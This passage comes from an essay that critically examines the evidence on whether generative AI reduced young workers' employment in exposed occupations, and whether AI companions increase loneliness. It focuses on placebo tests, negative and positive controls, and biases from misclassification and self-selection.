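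The test could not cleanly separate the effects of higher interest rates from those of ChatGPT. Higher rates affect hiring with a delay, so some of their effect would appear after November 2022 and look like an effect of ChatGPT.

Lodefalk and colleagues also studied employment, using tax records that cover every Swedish employee. They compared occupations within the same employer and month, and found that by early 2025 employment in exposed jobs had fallen by 5.5% relative to other jobs among 22- to 25-year-olds and risen by 1.3% among workers over 50. The pre-trend test fails at every age, partly because even small differences are statistically significant with millions of observations. For the youngest group, the earlier trend sloped slightly upwards, so it cannot explain the later fall.

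The paper also reports a placebo test that sets the start of treatment at July 2022, but this adds little because it uses the same data and reference period as the main event study. Only the marked start date changes, so the estimates for 2024 and 2025 are the same. A real placebo test would leave out all data after November 2022 and check whether a gap had already opened. The estimates do show that the gap was close to zero throughout 2023 and opened in the first half of 2024.

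That timing coincides with a change in the data. The latest occupation register Lodefalk and colleagues had was for 2023, so for 2024 and 2025 they used each worker's occupation from 2023 or earlier. A student who worked in a shop in 2023 and became an economist in 2024 still counts as a shop worker. Such errors seem more likely to exaggerate the decline than to hide part of it, because they misclassify young people in exposed jobs as working in less exposed ones and hardly affect older workers. Lodefalk and colleagues argue the opposite. The share of workers with no occupation code also rose, from about 10% in 2023 to 20% in 2025.

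The researchers could measure this problem with a placebo test. They would assign everyone in 2021 and 2022 their occupation from 2020 and see whether young people seem to disappear from exposed jobs in those years too. Until someone does this, the Swedish decline is weak support for the American one. Lodefalk and colleagues also cite a Finnish study that used the American team's within-firm design and found no decline among young workers.

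### Why older workers are an imperfect comparison group

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use experienced workers as what they call a placebo. Anything that hurt exposed occupations in general, such as a slump in technology spending, should have affected older workers in those occupations too. Their employment did not diverge, so the cause seems to affect young workers in particular.

Iscenko and Curto Millet illustrate a flaw in this reasoning with an imaginary occupation that has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. For one year, employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the youngest group, and no new 22-year-olds join it, so employment at ages 22 to 25 falls by 25%. The group aged 26 to 30 also loses its oldest members, but the former 25-year-olds replace them. A hiring freeze across all ages therefore looks like a loss of jobs only among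 the young.

The same arithmetic can produce a gap between exposed and less exposed jobs. Suppose people enter exposed jobs at 22, after college, and other jobs at 18. If both kinds of job stop hiring for a year, the exposed jobs lose a quarter of their 22- to 25-year-olds. The other jobs lose none, because their 21-year-olds turn 22.

It also weakens one of the main objections to the interest-rate explanation, that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Suppose exposed jobs cut their intake of 22-year-olds by 20% in spring 2022 and kept it at the new level. Each year a smaller cohort would replace a larger one, so the group aged 22 to 25 would shrink by 5% of its original size every year until spring 2026, without any further cut in hiring. In practice the adjustment would be quicker, since people also start at 23 or 24 and change employers. The job advertisements fit this pattern,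 because the gap that Liberty Street Economics reports levelled off after 2023 but did not close. Interest rates alone would not easily explain why hiring stayed low after they came down.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have two answers to the ageing argument. First, they find a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where exposed and less exposed jobs should differ less in how much they depend on new entrants. (The younger group is small and its figures are volatile.) Second, they find that hiring rates for young people in exposed and less exposed jobs diverged after 2022. These results make it unlikely that different ages of entry explain the whole gap, but they do not rule out a hiring slump that was deeper in exposed jobs for some reason other than AI.

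A better comparison would use new hiring at both junior and senior levels, since vacancies, unlike workers, do not age. If AI mainly replaces beginners, junior advertisements should have fallen further than senior ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet find that the two fell roughly in parallel in the most exposed occupations from spring 2022, and Liberty Street Economics finds no clear divergence either. For software, however, *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) estimates a relative decline of 14 to 15% in junior vacancies after ChatGPT's release, more than in related technical occupations.

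Advertisements are only a rough guide to hiring, because employers can fill several posts from one advertisement or none. Government records of hires show a different pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, compares early-career workers with older workers in the same industries and finds some evidence of a sudden drop in young people's job gains when ChatGPT came out. Ageing alone should not produce such a drop, because the comparison uses changes in hiring. But Iscenko and Curto Millet's objection applies here too, because hardly any employers could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT by late 2022. Employers might have reacted to what they expected AI to do, or something else may have changed at the same time.

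### Jobs where AI complements people

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare occupations by how people use AI in them, and consider this their most direct evidence on how AI might be causing the decline. They use data from Anthropic that classifies each use of its model Claude as either handing a task over to the model or working on it with the model. If AI is replacing beginners, the decline should appear mainly in occupations where people hand tasks over, whereas a general slump in office work should affect both kinds of occupation.

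The results fit the second prediction. In a regression that includes both kinds of use and the overall amount of use, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher in automation. The difference was about 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for workers over 50. Complementary uses had no significant association with young people's employment.

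Explanations based on interest rates or schooling do not obviously predict this combination, so it is among the better evidence for an effect of AI. But complementary jobs are not a true placebo, because AI may raise employment in them. The two kinds of occupation also differ in other ways, since the tasks people can hand over to a model are often routine ones that companies could also standardise, move abroad or postpone. Anthropic's usage data begin in 2025, after much of the decline, and the researchers describe the pattern for complementary use in the more recent releases as mixed.

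A natural check would be to repeat the regression for 2018 to 2022, when nobody was using Claude. If young people's employment was already falling in the occupations that later had the most automated use, the pattern would not be evidence of an effect of AI. The paper reports earlier trends by overall exposure but does not include this check for automation.

### Interest rates, remote work and education

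Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested rival explanations by adding controls. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed quintiles for ages 22 to 25, from November 2022 to June 2026, with standard errors in brackets. A value of −0.179 means employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed.

| What the comparison controls for | Difference |
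|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.179 (0.036) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.178 (0.041) |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −0.173 (0.040) |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −0.152 (0.046) |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −0.091 (0.053) |
| Interest rates, remote-work advertisements and college degrees | −0.080 (0.057) |

Controlling for interest rates barely changes the result, but this is a weak test. The control relies on how employment in each occupation responded to rate changes before 2020, when the effects were largest in goods industries such as construction. By that measure, exposed jobs are less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the study behind the measure to support their view,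 because it also found that higher rates hurt easily automated work most.

Tucker separately finds that industries with high AI exposure were not especially sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy, and estimates that such changes could account for up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline by mid-2025. Interest rates therefore remain a plausible reason the downturn began in 2022, but they probably do not explain most of its size.

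Remote work is a harder explanation to dismiss. It might hurt beginners because they are harder to train at a distance, and jobs that can be done from home largely have high AI exposure. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) included both remote work and AI exposure in the same analysis of early-career hiring, using online professional profiles and job advertisements. Hiring remained associated with remote work, but its association with AI exposure shrank sharply and was often not significant.

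Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran almost the same regression on their payroll data and got the opposite result. They estimated how much the share of new hires who are young had changed since 2019 for each standard deviation of exposure. By 2025, the estimate for AI was −1.06 percentage points on its own and −1.52 with remote work included. The estimate for remote work was −0.32 on its own and +0.59 with AI included. The two teams used different data, and one defined junior workers by role while the other used age, so it is unclear which difference explains the opposite results.

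The payroll version contains a failed placebo test. For 2018, four years before ChatGPT, the figure for AI exposure on its own is −0.43, with a standard error of 0.18. Young people's share of hires in exposed jobs therefore rose by a statistically significant amount between 2018 and 2019, for reasons unrelated to generative AI. With 2018 as the starting point instead of 2019, the figure for 2025 would be −0.63 instead of −1.06, or −0.93 instead of −1.52 with remote work included. Most of the decline remains, but the original figures overstate it if 2019 was an unusually good year for young applicants.

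Some evidence also counts against remote work as the full explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find slower growth for young people in exposed jobs even among occupations that nobody can do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. In Sweden, the further fall in job advertisements after ChatGPT's release occurred only in occupations less suited to remote work.

Of the three controls, the share of workers with a degree makes the largest difference, halving the estimate from −0.179 to −0.091. With all three controls, the estimate is −0.080 and no longer statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval, about −0.19 to 0.03, includes both zero and the original estimate, so the result does not show that AI had no effect.

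Whether to control for education depends on why educated workers are doing badly. If the pandemic damaged students' learning, or employers had hired too many graduates, education is a confounder and the smaller estimate is closer to the truth. But AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that people acquire through formal education, in which case controlling for education would remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. Krueger was unsure for the same reason whether to control for occupation when he estimated the wage premium for using computers.

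A third reason for the drop follows from the ageing argument. Most beginners in jobs that require a degree start at 22 or later, so a general hiring slump shrinks the youngest group in those jobs most. Controlling for education would correctly remove this part of the gap.

Splitting the data by education helps a little to separate the effect of AI from a slump in graduate hiring. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell almost regardless of AI exposure. In occupations where fewer than 30% do, employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed. A slump in graduate hiring cannot explain the second result, so education is unlikely to explain the whole decline. But the first result is what a general graduate slump would produce, and it agrees with Frank and colleagues' finding that recent graduates were missing from well-paid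 jobs as well as exposed ones. Further statistical analysis cannot do much more to separate the two explanations, because no occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates, so there are no unexposed graduate jobs to compare with.

### Payroll records compared with national data

Even a correct explanation of the payroll data might not apply to the whole country, because large firms and manufacturers are overrepresented among ADP's clients and the sample excludes any firm that opened or closed during the period. If young workers moved from firms in the sample to firms outside it, the data would show a drop in employment even though they had only changed employers.

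Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their payroll results with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. In the payroll data, young people's employment grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed quintile between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, the difference was only −2.2 points, with a confidence interval from −5.5 to +1.1 points, which excludes anything close to the payroll figure.

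The two sources agree well in professional services, information and finance, where the differences are −23.1 and −21.3 points. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs grew by 24.5 points more than the least exposed jobs in the survey but by 7.4 points less in the payroll data. Part of the discrepancy may come from the Census Bureau's new method of estimating immigration, which changed the survey's weights. Without weights, the survey's overall difference is −4.7 points, still a much smaller gap than in the payroll data. The decline in white-collar industries therefore looks real, but 19% is probably too high for the country as a whole.

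Tucker's government records cover far more employers than ADP's. In the most exposed fifth of combinations of industry and state, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch, while it was stable in less exposed industries. This makes it unlikely that the payroll result is only a peculiarity of ADP's clients. It is weaker evidence that AI is the cause, because the records don't list workers' occupations, and Tucker also finds some evidence that trends shifted around the start of the pandemic.

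Unemployment figures do not yet show a similar problem for graduates. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied the summer of 2026, when they expected any effect of AI to be easiest to detect. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change the result. AI could have hurt both comparison groups too, which would hide an effect on recent graduates. Graduates who take jobs in less exposed occupations also do not count as unemployed, so the finding is compatible with a real decline in exposed jobs.

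None of these data sets records whether the employers that stopped hiring young people were using AI. ADP's firms are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could only group states by how much their residents use Claude. The decline for young workers in the most exposed quintile was steepest in the states with the heaviest use, at about 19%. But those states may also have more technology firms and more remote work, so the same rival explanations apply.

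## Workers and firms that adopted AI compared with those that did not

Studies that record who uses AI can compare users with non-users in the same occupation, but self-selection is again a problem because workers and firms choose whether to adopt AI. Two large studies of this kind have different results. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard find near-zero effects on earnings, hours and hiring. In the United States, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) finds that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI. The table describes the latest versions of both studies, from March and May 2026.

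| | Denmark | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of adoption | Survey of about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations | 199 million job advertisements from 281,000 firms |
| Who counts as an adopter | Workers who have ever used a chatbot for work; workplaces that encourage chatbot use | Firms that have advertised at least one job building generative AI into their work |
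| Comparison group | Workers in the same occupation who have never used one and whose employer does not encourage it; workplaces that do not encourage it | All other firms |
| Outcomes | Official monthly records of earnings and hours, to December 2024 | LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers, to March 2025 |
| Main result | No effect on earnings larger than 2% | Junior employment about 9% lower after six quarters, with no fall in senior employment |

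To find adopters, Hosseini and Lichtinger searched the job advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", then had a language model pick out the jobs that involved putting the technology to use. This identified 10,433 adopters, or 3.7% of firms. Adopters average 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms, and are about four times as likely to be in the information sector.

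### Danish chatbot users were already earning more

Danish chatbot users earned more than the comparison group, by about 9% if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4% if it did not, but the gap existed before ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard measured each worker's earnings relative to November 2022 and found that neither group of users pulled further ahead after the launch. Comparing pay in 2024 alone would have made the earlier gap look like an effect of chatbots, the same mistake that the pencil test exposed in research on computers.

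The earlier trends were not quite parallel, because users' earnings were already growing slightly faster. The month-by-month estimates, which leave this drift in, rule out effects larger than 3%. The 2% figure comes from a regression that gives users their own time trend. (An earlier version of the study ruled out average effects larger than 1%, as FlowingData (2025) noted.)

Humlum and Vestergaard also tested the groups in which an effect should be largest. They found none among daily users, people who reported saving over an hour a day, or workers whose employers provided both a chatbot and training. They also found no effect when they used only the differences in chatbot use that came from employers' policies, which should depend less on a worker's own ambition.

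Workplaces that encouraged chatbots had no unusual change in total hours, and the estimates rule out effects above 2%. The share of their staff aged 22 to 25 changed by no more than a third of a percentage point relative to other workplaces. Young people's employment fell in several of the exposed occupations, but by about the same amount whether or not the employer encouraged chatbots.

### Junior employment at American adopters

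From 2015 to 2022, junior employment at firms that later adopted AI moved in parallel with that at other firms. It began to fall behind in early 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a similar gap, 9%, when they compared junior with senior staff inside each firm. They also ran an event study around each firm's first AI advertisement. Junior employment was flat for the eight quarters before the advertisement, started falling about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after eight quarters.

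They tested several other explanations:

- **Relabelling.** Firms might have started giving junior staff more senior titles. Job titles and years of experience within each level changed in almost the same way at adopters and other firms, so this is unlikely to matter much.
- **Interest rates.** If adopters are unusually sensitive to borrowing costs, they should also have cut jobs after unexpected rate rises between 2015 and 2021. Their junior employment showed no significant difference, and their total employment rose slightly relative to other firms. But those surprises were much smaller than the rate increases of 2022 and 2023, so the test says little about how firms respond to a large one.
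- **A shortage of junior applicants.** Adopters also posted fewer advertisements after 2022, which points to weaker demand for workers. These figures do not separate junior from senior posts, however, so they also fit a general hiring cutback. Juniors make up 41% of adopters' staff but about half of their new hires, and an equal cut in all hiring would shrink the junior group faster.
- **A technology boom and bust.** Hosseini and Lichtinger argue that a bust should follow a relative rise in junior jobs at adopters, and overall there was none. In the occupations most exposed to AI there was one. Relative to the least exposed jobs, and to the same gap at other firms, junior employment in them rose by 0.14 on a logarithmic scale between 2018 and late 2022, then lost half of that gain.

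The paper calls senior staff in the last comparison "placebo-like" because senior employment in exposed jobs kept rising. That rise is evidence against a slump that hit everyone in those jobs. But a hiring slump hurts beginners most, so senior staff are no better a placebo than the older workers in the payroll study.

The study's most dramatic figure, a fall of about 80% in junior hiring at adopters, needs correcting for firm size. Hosseini and Lichtinger divide the estimated fall, 4.0 hires per quarter relative to other firms, by the average for all firms, about 5. Adopters are much larger and hire roughly 15 juniors per quarter, so the fall is closer to 25% of their own junior hiring. Even that may be too high, because the regression measures the change in the number of hires, not the percentage change. If every firm had cut junior hiring by 20%, adopters would have lost about 3 hires each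 and other firms less than 1, and the regression would have shown a spurious effect of about 2 hires. The employment estimates use logarithms and do not have this problem.

### What earlier trends cannot catch

Suppose a firm's managers decide in 2023 to employ fewer junior staff. They stop recruiting graduates and advertise for an engineer to automate some of the work. Junior employment falls after the advertisement but was stable before it, so the pre-trend test passes even though the firm might have made the same cuts without AI. Comparing firms that adopted at different times doesn't help, because each firm's advertisement coincides with its own reorganisation.

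Firms may stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work later. Hosseini and Lichtinger favour this explanation for the speed of the decline, and point out that mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and spring 2023. In that case, AI caused the decline through firms' expectations, and the jobs might return if those expectations prove wrong.

Even so, the timing is hard to explain. Before 2023 only about 30 firms a month posted their first AI advertisement, so roughly 500 of the 10,433 eventual adopters had done so when the decline began. By mid-2024 about 60% of them had. If each of those firms had lost the full 8% of its junior staff on the day it advertised, the average loss across all eventual adopters would have been about 5%, but the estimate for mid-2024 is 9%. Much of the decline must therefore have happened at firms that had not yet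 advertised, yet the event study shows no decline before the advertisement. The two analyses weight firms differently, which may explain some of the discrepancy, but until the rest is explained, the flat trend before adoption is less reassuring than it appears.

Using job advertisements to identify adopters is also a problem because advertising is part of hiring, which largely determines the outcome. A firm that stops recruiting can never count as an adopter. This probably makes adopters look healthier than other firms, which would make a decline harder to find. But the advertisements date from as late as March 2025, so a firm that changed its staffing strategy in 2023 may have advertised for an AI engineer because of that change.

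Firms that adopt AI may also have more remote work. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026) find in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* that the gap between junior and senior job advertisements in exposed occupations opened in 2021–22 and did not change abruptly when ChatGPT came out. Differences in remote work account for what would have looked like an effect of ChatGPT in a simple before-and-after comparison. Hosseini and Lichtinger control for changes in each industry's junior and senior employment, but remote work also varies between firms in the same industry.

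### How an estimate of zero can be wrong

A study that reports no effect can pass all the usual falsification tests simply because it could not have detected one.

Misclassification is a common reason. Let $\delta$ be the true effect of using AI, $a$ the share of the comparison group that uses it anyway, and $b$ the share of supposed adopters that does not. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome and the effect is the same for everyone, the study will on average estimate

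$$\hat\delta = \delta\,(1 - a - b)$$

With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.1$, a true effect of 5% looks like 2.5%.

In the Danish workplaces, about 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work even where employers did nothing to promote them. Where employers encouraged use but offered neither training nor their own chatbot, 76% had. So $a$ is 0.41, $b$ is 0.24, and the comparison captures only about 35% of the effect of going from no users to all users.

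Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbots can explain at most 0.14 points of the 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment. They multiply the largest decline consistent with their data at workplaces that encourage chatbot use (0.33 points) by the share of workplaces that do so (43%). This assumes that chatbots had no effect at other workplaces. If the effect instead depends on how many workers use chatbots, the largest decline consistent with the data is 0.33/0.35, or 0.94 points, for a workplace where everyone uses them. About 60% of all the workers surveyed had used one, which gives a possible decline of 0.57 points, nearly the whole fall. This figure is at the far end of a confidence interval centred near zero, so it is not evidence that chatbots caused the fall, but the data do not rule out that they caused nearly all of it.

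The same arithmetic helps reconcile the Danish and American results. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up about 8% of employment in the Danish occupations studied. If their numbers fell by 9% relative to other workers, as junior employment did at American adopters, their share would drop by about 0.7 points, which the Danish estimates rule out. But if the workplace comparison picks up only 35% of the effect, the expected drop is 0.23 points, which is compatible with those estimates. The two studies also define adoption differently. The Danish study looks at workplaces that encourage staff to use a chatbot, which is a much smaller step than recruiting someone to build AI into the business, the definition used in the American study.

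The earnings result is harder to dismiss as misclassification. Only a little over half of the workers who had ever used a chatbot for work did so weekly, but the study found no effect among daily users either. If the study missed a real effect, a better explanation may be that pay responds slowly. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. The study would probably have detected a matching 3% rise in pay, but not a rise half that size. The finding is therefore weak evidence of whether chatbots made people more productive.

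Spillovers can also hide an effect, because comparing users with non-users removes any loss they share. Humlum and Vestergaard found that non-users fared much the same whether or not their employer encouraged chatbots, and 99.5% of non-users surveyed said chatbots had not affected their earnings. They also use an economic model to argue that adopters can affect other workers only if adopters' own pay or employment changes. Neither the survey nor the model covers a hiring freeze based on expectations, which could affect every employer in an occupation, and people who were never hired did not answer the survey. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest such freezes as one possible cause of the fall in young people's employment.

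The American estimate could be too small for similar reasons, since many firms use AI without advertising for specialists. When Hosseini and Lichtinger added firms where at least one employee's LinkedIn profile described such work, the number of adopters rose from 10,433 to 38,441 and the estimate stayed at about 9%. They find this reassuring, but it is a little surprising, because one employee's project should affect a firm less than deliberate recruitment. The estimate would probably also stay the same if the decline came from some other trait that technology-minded firms share.

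### Positive controls

Laboratories guard against false negatives by including a sample known to contain the substance they are testing for. If the test misses it, negative results on other samples can't be trusted. Researchers studying AI can run an equivalent check by testing whether the same data and method detect an effect that is already known to exist and is about the size they claim to rule out.

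Humlum and Vestergaard offer something similar. By December 2024, chatbot users had increased the time they worked in their latest occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, because more of them had recently changed occupation. The researchers take this as reassurance that their method can detect effects. The data are precise enough to reveal a difference of that size in job changes, but nobody knew beforehand whether chatbots make people change occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard also acknowledge that the cause may run the other way, because people new to an occupation may find chatbots especially useful.

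Reverse causation could produce their graph, which is flat before ChatGPT's release and rises afterwards. Suppose people are more likely to use a chatbot during their first two years in an occupation. A survey in late 2024 would then find many users who changed occupation after late 2022, even if chatbots never led anyone to switch. The researchers could check this with their 2023 survey. If being new to an occupation explains the pattern, the rise among users in that survey should begin in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT existed.

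The result on job changes also shows a weakness in the 2% bound. In the regression that gives users their own trend, the estimate for 2024 is only 1.3%, compared with 4% at the end of the year in the monthly estimates. Part of the difference comes from averaging over the year. Humlum and Vestergaard explain that the rest arises because the trend absorbs some of an effect that builds up gradually. The trend would also absorb some of a gradual effect on earnings, so the 3% bound from the monthly estimates is safer.

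A positive control for earnings could use a pay rise that some of the surveyed workers received on a known date under a collective agreement. If the rise was about 2% and the regression detected it, the claim to have ruled out effects of that size would be much stronger. This would not test whether the survey correctly identifies chatbot users. To test that, the survey would have to ask about something with a known effect on pay, such as a recent promotion, and researchers would check whether the answers predicted pay rises in official records.

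The American interest-rate test also needs a positive control, because it relies on finding no difference. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite earlier research showing that small firms respond more to monetary policy than large ones. They could run the same regression on small and large firms in their own data. If the regression did not detect that difference, its null result for adopters and other firms would be uninformative.

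### Four further tests

Bonuses paid in early 2023 for work done in 2022 would be a good negative control outcome for the Danish study. Chatbots can hardly have affected that work, but a worker whose career was advancing quickly in late 2022 would probably have received a larger bonus. The test would catch a recent change that the earlier trend is too short to show. If users' bonuses rose more than non-users', that would suggest users were about to pull ahead anyway, and an estimate of zero could hide a loss from AI. Bonuses are rare in some of the occupations, especially teaching, so the test would work best for marketing, finance and software.

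A new system for expense claims, introduced since late 2022, is a suitable placebo treatment for Danish workplaces because it saves too little time to change how many people a workplace employs. Employers that update such software are probably more modern and better managed than average. Similarly, Humlum and Vestergaard find that firms encouraging chatbots are slightly younger and more productive. But the reasons for adopting the two only partly overlap, since a firm might promote chatbots because it is struggling, which is no reason to replace its expenses system.

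Junior employment in the occupations least exposed to AI could serve as a negative control outcome, and the American data already include it. Hosseini and Lichtinger report only how junior employment in more exposed occupations changed relative to these. If adopters also lost junior staff in jobs that AI can hardly do, a general cutback would be a more likely explanation than AI. This test could detect bias from restructuring and borrowing costs, but not from remote work, which affects few of these jobs. Only about 10% of adopters' junior staff work in these occupations, so the estimate may be imprecise.

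The researchers could run a placebo test that dates "adoption" from a firm's first advertisement for someone to install new security software. Such software should not replace junior staff, but the firms that buy it, like AI adopters, are large, technical and changing their systems. Many of them will also have adopted AI, so the analysis should adjust for that. The placebo advertisements should be about as rare as the AI ones, because the dispute over scientists' use of language models showed that results can depend on how often the marker appears. A fall in junior employment after the placebo advertisements would cast serious doubt on the AI estimate. Finding no fall would not rule out that firms adopted AI because they had already decided to employ fewer juniors, since firms with that plan have no particular reason to buy security software.

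## AI companions and loneliness: outcomes that AI cannot have caused

When researchers find that people who use AI as a friend are lonelier than others, the AI may have isolated them, or they may have started using it because they were already lonely. A negative control can help distinguish these explanations. Loneliness from before the companion existed can serve as one, because the companion cannot have caused it.

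The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who had used it as a companion reported more loneliness, but Gault does not give the size of the difference.

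Gallup's researchers write that lonely people may turn to AI, that AI companionship may affect people's social lives, or that a third factor may explain both loneliness and AI companionship. The survey points to several possible third factors. For example, young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship, and those who often talked online to strangers or online-only friends were lonelier than those who mostly talked to family and friends they knew in person.

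The sample is another limitation. According to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026), Gallup used nonprobability online samples in 14 of the countries, meaning it did not draw respondents at random from the population. People who join online survey panels may be unusual in both their loneliness and their use of AI. Gallup interviewed random samples face to face in the other two countries, so finding the same association there would be somewhat reassuring.

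### Assigned use and chosen use

A four-week randomised trial by researchers at OpenAI and MIT shows the problem of self-selection in a single group of people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people either to type to ChatGPT or to speak to a version with a neutral or a more engaging voice. They also varied whether people talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

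The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

The trial randomly assigned the engaging voice, but participants decided whether to talk for five minutes a day or thirty. If lonely people talk longer, heavy users will end the trial lonelier than light users even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. A news report about the heavy users alone could easily have presented the association as the result of a randomised trial, even though usage time was not randomised.

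However, the two results are compatible, because the researchers randomised the kind of conversation and not the amount. Suppose ten extra minutes a day raised loneliness by 1 point on a 60-point scale, and the engaging voice led people to talk for two minutes a day longer than text did. Loneliness would then differ by only 0.2 points between the two groups. If scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of that comparison is about 0.9, so the trial would almost certainly miss the difference. Either self-selection or a real effect of heavy use could therefore produce this pattern.

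A simple placebo test could help separate the two explanations. The researchers could check whether people who used the chatbot heavily during the trial were already lonelier on the first day. Use during the trial can't have caused that earlier loneliness, but previous use of ChatGPT could have, so it would be best to run the test on people who had rarely used a chatbot before.

The trial also had no group that went without AI, so it cannot show whether using a chatbot at all affects loneliness. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included such a group. It assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. Loneliness and relationships did not differ significantly between the groups.

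That result rules out a large short-term effect but not a modest one. With about 90 people in each group, a comparison of final loneliness scores has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Adjusting for initial loneliness could lower the detectable difference to about 0.25 standard deviations, if initial and final scores correlate at 0.8. The participants were also paid to talk to Replika, and more than a third were married or living with a partner. Someone who seeks out an AI companion after a divorce and talks to it every evening for a year might react differently.

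Guingrich and Graziano report that people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also said it had a greater effect on their relationships. Nobody randomised how humanlike people found it, so this association has the same weakness as the one with chosen hours. Some people may also give stronger answers on every questionnaire. To check for this, Guingrich and Graziano planned to test for the same association among people who had played word games, which serve as a placebo treatment. Word games barely resemble a person, so a similar association there would suggest that the answers reflect the respondents more than the chatbot.

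*Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026) reports another experiment, at the University of British Columbia, in which talking to other students reduced students' loneliness by about 9% and talking to a chatbot reduced it by about 2%. A chatbot may therefore be a poor substitute for a person without making anybody lonelier. Its estimated effect, like any uplift estimate, depends on the alternative it is compared with.

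### Following people for a year

Longer studies usually have to let people choose whether to use a companion. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) uses data on more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. The Star reported the study in *Lonely?* (2026), with the headline claim that talking to a chatbot will make readers lonelier.

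A common way to analyse such data is to ask whether people become lonelier after periods in which they used AI more than they usually do:

$$L_{i,t+1} = \alpha_i + \phi L_{it} + \beta A_{it} + \varepsilon_{i,t+1}$$

Here $L_{it}$ is person $i$'s loneliness in survey $t$, $A_{it}$ is their use of AI for companionship, and $\alpha_i$ is a constant for each person, as in the equation for the support agents. The coefficient $\beta$ shows whether more use comes before more loneliness, given how lonely the person already was. The researcher can then swap the two variables to see whether loneliness comes before more use.

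Checking whether loneliness predicts later AI companion use works as a falsification test. If it does, lonelier people are selecting themselves into AI companionship, and a simple comparison of users with non-users will exaggerate any harm. But loneliness can lead to AI use even if AI use also increases loneliness. A lonely person might turn to a chatbot, see less of their friends and become lonelier still.

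Showing that chatbot use came before an increase in loneliness doesn't rule out confounding either. Suppose someone's partner moves out in March. They start talking to a chatbot in April, while friends are still calling every day, and feel loneliest in July, after the calls have stopped. The chatbot use came before the increase in loneliness, but the separation caused both. The Star reports that the researchers also tracked major life events, which should help in such cases. But this can't account for changes the survey didn't ask about, such as a friend gradually growing distant, so the headline is more confident than this kind of study allows.

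### Acne, headaches and height

Researchers have already disputed this kind of evidence in studies of friendship. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used Framingham Heart Study records, which *Common sense* describes as covering more than 12,000 people over 32 years, to argue that obesity spreads from person to person. In 2007 they reported that a person's chance of becoming obese rose by 57% if a friend became obese. They later reported similar patterns for many other traits, and *Sex, Sport, IGF-1 and the Community Effect in Height Hypothesis* lists loneliness among them.

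Their method, in simplified form, was

$$Y_{i,t+1} = a + b_1 Y_{it} + b_2 Y_{j,t+1} + b_3 Y_{jt} + \text{controls} + \text{error}$$

where $Y_i$ is a person's own weight status and $Y_j$ is their friend's. (For a yes-or-no outcome such as obesity, the left-hand side is the log odds.) The coefficient $b_2$ is supposed to measure the friend's influence. Friends tend to be alike before they meet, and the friend's earlier status, $Y_{jt}$, is there to account for that. But it cannot account for everything that friends share. A fast-food restaurant that opens near both of their homes would also make $b_2$ positive.

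Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, applied an analysis of social network effects to three traits that friends should hardly be able to pass to each other. In a survey of American teenagers, they found apparent spread of all three. Having a friend with acne was associated with 62% higher odds of having acne, and having a friend with headaches with 47% higher odds of headaches. Each extra centimetre in a friend's height was associated with about 0.2 centimetres in a person's own. After Cohen-Cole and Fletcher adjusted for the environment that friends share, the estimates shrank and were no longer statistically significant.

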